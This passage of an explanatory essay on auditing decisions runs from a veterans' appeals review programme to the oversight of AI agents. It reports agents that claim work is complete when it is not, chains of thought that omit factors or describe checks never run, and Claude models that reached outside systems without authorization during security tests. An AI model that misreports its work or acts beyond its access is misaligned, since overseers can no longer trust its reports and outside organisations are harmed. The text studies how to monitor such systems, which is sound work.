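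They attribute this to a conflict between the programme's two aims. Every error a reviewer recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board reported, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly if it wanted a good figure. It reported that 94% of its decisions were accurate. Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans* (2019) quotes David Ames, a co-author who had once run the review office, calling this "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, add that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

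At that accuracy rate, reviewers would have asked for corrections in only about 6% of the drafts they read. Even if judges made every correction, the other drafts would go out unchanged, including any with errors that reviewers missed or chose not to count.

The study measures whether a review improved the case reviewed. It can't show whether the programme made judges more careful overall, because every judge faced the same chance of review. If the prospect of a memo had improved all their drafts, reviewed and unreviewed cases would both have improved, and the comparison would still have shown no difference. Such deterrence seems unlikely here because reviewers seldom objected, but ruling it out would have required some judges to be exempt from review.

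The Board's sampling was sound, and a random sample should give a fair estimate of the error rate, but only for what the reviewers count as errors. If the auditors of the 1,000 decisions had missed half of the errors in every file, the weighted estimate would have been about 3.4% instead of 6.7%. A larger sample would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

One way to catch this problem is to compare the reviewers' verdicts with those of someone with no stake in the accuracy rate. The US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which hears appeals from the Board's decisions, provides such a check. The court sees only the cases that veterans choose to appeal, so its reversal rate isn't the Board's error rate. But if the court keeps reversing decisions that reviewers passed, the reviewers are missing something. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the Board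 now tracks these outcomes alongside a monthly random sample of drafts, but it hasn't fully assessed why the most common errors occur.

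## What carries over to the oversight of automated decisions?

A bank that replaces its loan officer with a computer system still has to decide which files to read. Blackwell's theorem and the formula for V apply as before, because neither depends on who or what turns the evidence into a decision. But the files look different, and the bank can learn more about the other files from reading one.

### Records and explanations

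The evidence behind an automated decision includes the inputs, such as the pay slips in an application. An AI agent, which is a language model that can use other software, may also search the web or query a database before it decides, and whatever it retrieves becomes part of the evidence. If separate software logs these steps as they happen, an auditor can see which documents the agent retrieved and what each query returned.

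Language models also often write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Because the system that made the decision wrote this text, it is closer to an officer's memo explaining a refusal than to the evidence in the file. The chain of thought may leave out something that affected the decision or mention a check that never took place, so an auditor still has to compare it with the records.

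An agent's report that it has finished a job can be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external test. Under Jarmak's rule, an agent's report can mark work as ready for checking, but only independently observed evidence can mark it as complete.

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) enforces a similar rule with a separate program. In one example, an agent decides whether a report of a software vulnerability is ready for investigation. The report needs a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. The program fixes these requirements before any checking begins. It then records the result of every check and blocks any conclusion that the results don't justify. If the curator's review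 is missing, the program points the agent to the link, which may still be enough.

Khosravi and Huo tested the program on 480 tasks built from public records such as drug recalls and clinical trial registrations. An agent that could see the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks, while the program let none through. When the program only refused unjustified conclusions, agents gave up too early and scored an average of 30.1 out of 100 for justified conclusions. Pointing them to the remaining checks raised the score to 45.5. When the program also ran those checks itself, the score reached 59.2, the maximum possible on these tasks.

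The main tests used a model from 2024, so newer systems may report fewer unjustified conclusions. The program's design prevents it from reporting any, but this guarantees only that the recorded checks support the conclusion. If the requirements are wrong or a check returns a false result, the program will report a false conclusion, just as an auditor may be deceived by forged pay slips.

A log of searches doesn't show how a system weighed what it found, so the written reasoning still matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores this reasoning on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer. Both differ from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the process that produced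 the answer. Nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation.

Emmons and colleagues used another language model to score each text from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage. To test this scorer, they damaged good texts on purpose. Deleting an important step lowered the coverage score, and putting the text into code lowered the legibility score. They then scored five models current in 2025. Average legibility ranged from 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95% to 99%.

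These scores are encouraging, but they come from correct answers to hard problems. Emmons and colleagues left out easy problems because a model can solve them without writing anything down, so the text may be a justification added afterwards. They left out wrong answers so that confused reasoning wouldn't affect the scores. An auditor of loan decisions mostly faces routine cases and looks for the wrong answers among them. The study also scored the models' full internal reasoning, whereas a bank that buys a system may see only a summary.

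### Reruns and copies

An auditor can test an automated system's explanation by changing one input and running the system again. If a refused application succeeds with a different postcode, the postcode mattered, even if the written reasoning never mentions it. The same test wouldn't work on a human officer, who would remember the first application. The nearest equivalent for human decisions is the fictitious job applications that Kline and Walters used to look for discrimination, but each employer in those experiments received only a handful.

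If the supplier has updated the system since the decision, a rerun tests a different system from the one that made it. Many systems also give varying answers to the same input, so an auditor may need many runs to detect a difference. With approval rates of 50% and 60%, for example, an auditor would need nearly 400 runs of each version of the application for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. A rerun also shows only what the system would have decided, so it can't fill in the missing results for applicants who were refused.

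Copies of a system also share its faults. If one officer misreads a type of pay slip, other officers may still read it correctly, but every copy of the system is likely to make the same mistake. Finding the fault in one file can therefore improve thousands of later decisions, and V should include that benefit.

For the same reason, agreement between copies is weak evidence. Suppose five automated reviewers are each right 80% of the time, and all five approve a decision that had a 50% chance of being right before they reviewed it.

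| How the reviewers' errors are related | Chance that a majority of the five is right | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 99.9% |
| Identical in half of cases, independent in the rest | 87% | 85% |
| Always identical | 80% | 80% |

*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which the gain from a majority vote of five likewise fell from 11 percentage points to zero as errors went from independent to fully shared. Reviewers from different suppliers may not be independent either, so a supervisor has to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

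Discipline also works differently, because a fixed system doesn't become more careful when head office announces a higher audit rate. The people who build or configure it might, because they can respond to the findings. But if they train it to win the auditors' approval, they risk the problem Prendergast describes, where a subordinate repeats the supervisor's hunch.

Automated reviewers make it possible to read far more files. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic investigated security tests in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, found three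 incidents. The automated search that helped assemble those transcripts had missed some, and one of the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. It was discovered only because Anthropic was gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reading one transcript per minute would need about 77 working years to do the same. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

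The first investigation went wrong in choosing what to read, and reducing the effort of reading doesn't fix that by itself. The scan found all four known incidents, but at 95% confidence, that result is consistent with missing up to half of such incidents. A Claude model may also overlook the same things in a transcript as the Claude model that produced it. People could read a random sample of the transcripts that the first stage didn't flag to see what it misses.

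### Choosing between an answer and a reviewer's correction

An automated reviewer can also replace an answer with its own. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studies a supervisor who has a batch of answers from one model and several possible reviewers. For the whole batch, the supervisor either keeps the original answers or chooses one reviewer to read them and releases that reviewer's answers instead.

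A model's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to how well it reviews another model's answers. In one test, two models had each answered 803 of 1,000 questions correctly alone. They then reviewed the answers of a third model, which had got 786 right. One reviewer corrected 98 errors but changed 122 right answers to wrong ones, leaving 762 correct, which was worse than no review. The other corrected 93 errors and made only 66 right answers wrong, leaving 813 correct.

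The supervisor has to buy keys, which are verified correct answers, to find out which option is best. Bui and Mai call this an audit, but a key reveals the state itself rather than the evidence behind a decision, so it can expose a mistake that nobody could have detected from that evidence.

The supervisor doesn't need every key. Suppose the supervisor is considering option i. For each rival option j, let

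U(i, j) = j's lead over i on the questions with known keys + the most that j could gain on i in the other questions

The supervisor can stop buying keys and choose i once U(i, j) is at most h for every rival j, where h is the number of correct answers the supervisor is willing to give up. Choosing i then gives up at most h correct answers relative to any rival, whatever the remaining keys turn out to be.

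For example, suppose two reviewers answer four questions. The first answers A, B, A, D and the second answers A, C, B, D, so their scores can differ only on the middle two questions. If the key to the second question is B, the first reviewer leads by one and the second can at most tie on the third question, so the supervisor can choose the first reviewer with h = 0. If the key is D, both reviewers are wrong and the supervisor also needs the third key.

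Sometimes the supervisor has to pay for reviews too. Suppose there is one question, a review costs 1, a key costs 4, and the reviewer agrees with the original answer three times out of four. If the supervisor buys the review first, the key is needed only when the two answers differ, because otherwise it makes no difference which one the supervisor chooses. The expected cost is 1 + ¼ × 4 = 2. Buying the key first costs 4 and also settles the matter, since the supervisor can keep a correct original or replace a wrong one. With one question, starting with the review is cheaper on average if its price is below the price of the key times the chance of agreement.

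Over a batch, reviews and keys can be complements, like the matching bits. Suppose the original and correct answers are both A, and the reviewer's answer, which the supervisor hasn't yet seen, is B. If the supervisor sees only the review, the reviewer could still be one ahead on this question, which seeing only the key would rule out. Seeing both shows that the reviewer is one behind, which can offset a possible gain elsewhere in the batch. The review therefore has no value by itself, but it is worth one answer to a supervisor who has the key.

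Finding the decisive evidence can also be much harder than recognising it afterwards. Bui and Mai construct batches in which a single purchase would settle the choice, but every valid search method needs at least (n + 1)/2 purchases on average in some of these batches, where n is the number of unsettled questions. With 99 unsettled questions, that is an average of at least 50 purchases.

The experiments used saved answers from three sources. In the first, four language models reviewed one another's answers to 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test. In the second, a small model wrote and checked 896 numerical reports, using three different sets of reviewing instructions. The table shows how many keys the supervisor had to buy to choose an option within one percentage point of the best, when all the reviews were already available. The targeted method buys the key with the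 largest expected reduction in the leads that rivals could still reach.

| Order of buying keys | Keys for 700 multiple-choice questions | Keys for 256 numerical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 599 | 248 |
| Random, but disagreements first | 250 | 159 |
| Best simple order in earlier trials | 239 | 159 |
| Targeted | 223 | 157 |
| Fewest possible, knowing every key | 145 | 118 |

Most of the reduction in keys comes from skipping questions on which all the options give the same answer. The targeted method needs 27 fewer keys than checking questions in random order with disagreements first. Part of this advantage depends on 300 further keys, which Bui and Mai used to estimate which answers were likely to be right. Without that estimate, the method needs only about two more keys per batch, so a supervisor shouldn't collect keys just to make the estimate. On the numerical reports, an existing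 method that tries to reduce uncertainty about which option is best did slightly better, with 154 keys.

On 1,000 further multiple-choice questions, the targeted method chose the right option 79.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% when choosing by how well each model did alone, a difference of 2.9 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.4). Obtaining all 700 keys before choosing gave 80.0%, so the improvement comes from judging reviewers by their reviews, and the targeted order only reduces the number of keys needed. On the numerical reports, both ways of choosing gave 32.8%. The multiple-choice questions came from a set weighted towards questions on which models disagree, so the gain could be smaller on ordinary work.

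The order of purchases mattered more when reviews were expensive. In one comparison, questions came in batches of eight, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a review cost four times as much as a key. Always buying a question's key before its review cost 22.5 on average, while the reverse order cost 29.1. The best plan that could choose between a key and a review at each step cost 22.3.

The third source, a set of 48 reports on the accuracy of electricity demand forecasts in Singapore, shows the danger of checking only disagreements. For each report, the supervisor could publish either the figure the model quoted or the latest figure from the model's own calculations. The two figures differed in five reports, and recomputing those five showed that both were wrong every time. The two options were therefore equally often correct, but recomputing only those five reports could not show whether the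 matching figures in the other 43 were correct.

Bui and Mai then recomputed the figures for the 43 reports where the two options agreed, and found that both gave the same wrong figure in 35 of them. Each option was right in only eight of the 48 reports. A supervisor who checked the five disagreements would have learned that it didn't matter which option to use, but not that neither was fit to publish. Checking two of the agreeing reports at random would have had a 97% chance of exposing a shared error.

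### What people do with sources

A person who reviews an automated answer may see the answer alone, the system's explanation of it, or the sources behind it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared these in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when they also had sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself.

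*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024) reports an earlier experiment that shows why people still like explanations. Participants who checked factual claims with a model's explanation were about as accurate as those who used a search engine, and faster. But they trusted the explanation too much when it was wrong.

Both results make sense if an explanation usually repeats any error in the answer it supports. A source that the model didn't write can contradict the answer, but only if the reviewer reads it. A bank could therefore show its reviewers the income figure the system used next to the relevant line of the pay slip, instead of a paragraph about why the applicant is a poor risk. Jarmak notes that a reviewer can appear ineffective when the real problem is that the interface hides the evidence.

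The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and override its decisions, and must have the training and authority to do so. The Act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It doesn't specify what share of decisions a person must review.

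The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### An outside reader

Logs that a company keeps to itself don't help outsiders judge what it says about its systems. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a published report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the possibility that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The evaluation organisation METR read a fuller internal version, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

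Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The audit did not overturn the conclusion that the risk is low, but it changed the reasons for believing it. A risk that is low because the models can't do much harm will rise as they improve, while one that is low because of good monitoring might not. Somebody deciding how far to rely on Anthropic's monitoring could therefore reasonably choose differently after reading the withheld examples.

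The audit was still limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's own internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, though it removed none.

METR had more access for its next two publications, in November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

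The wider access came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might have reached a different view. The public can't check METR's conclusions against the missing evidence, much as a head office can't when it sees only its branches' loan approvals. The public does have a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows where the gaps are.
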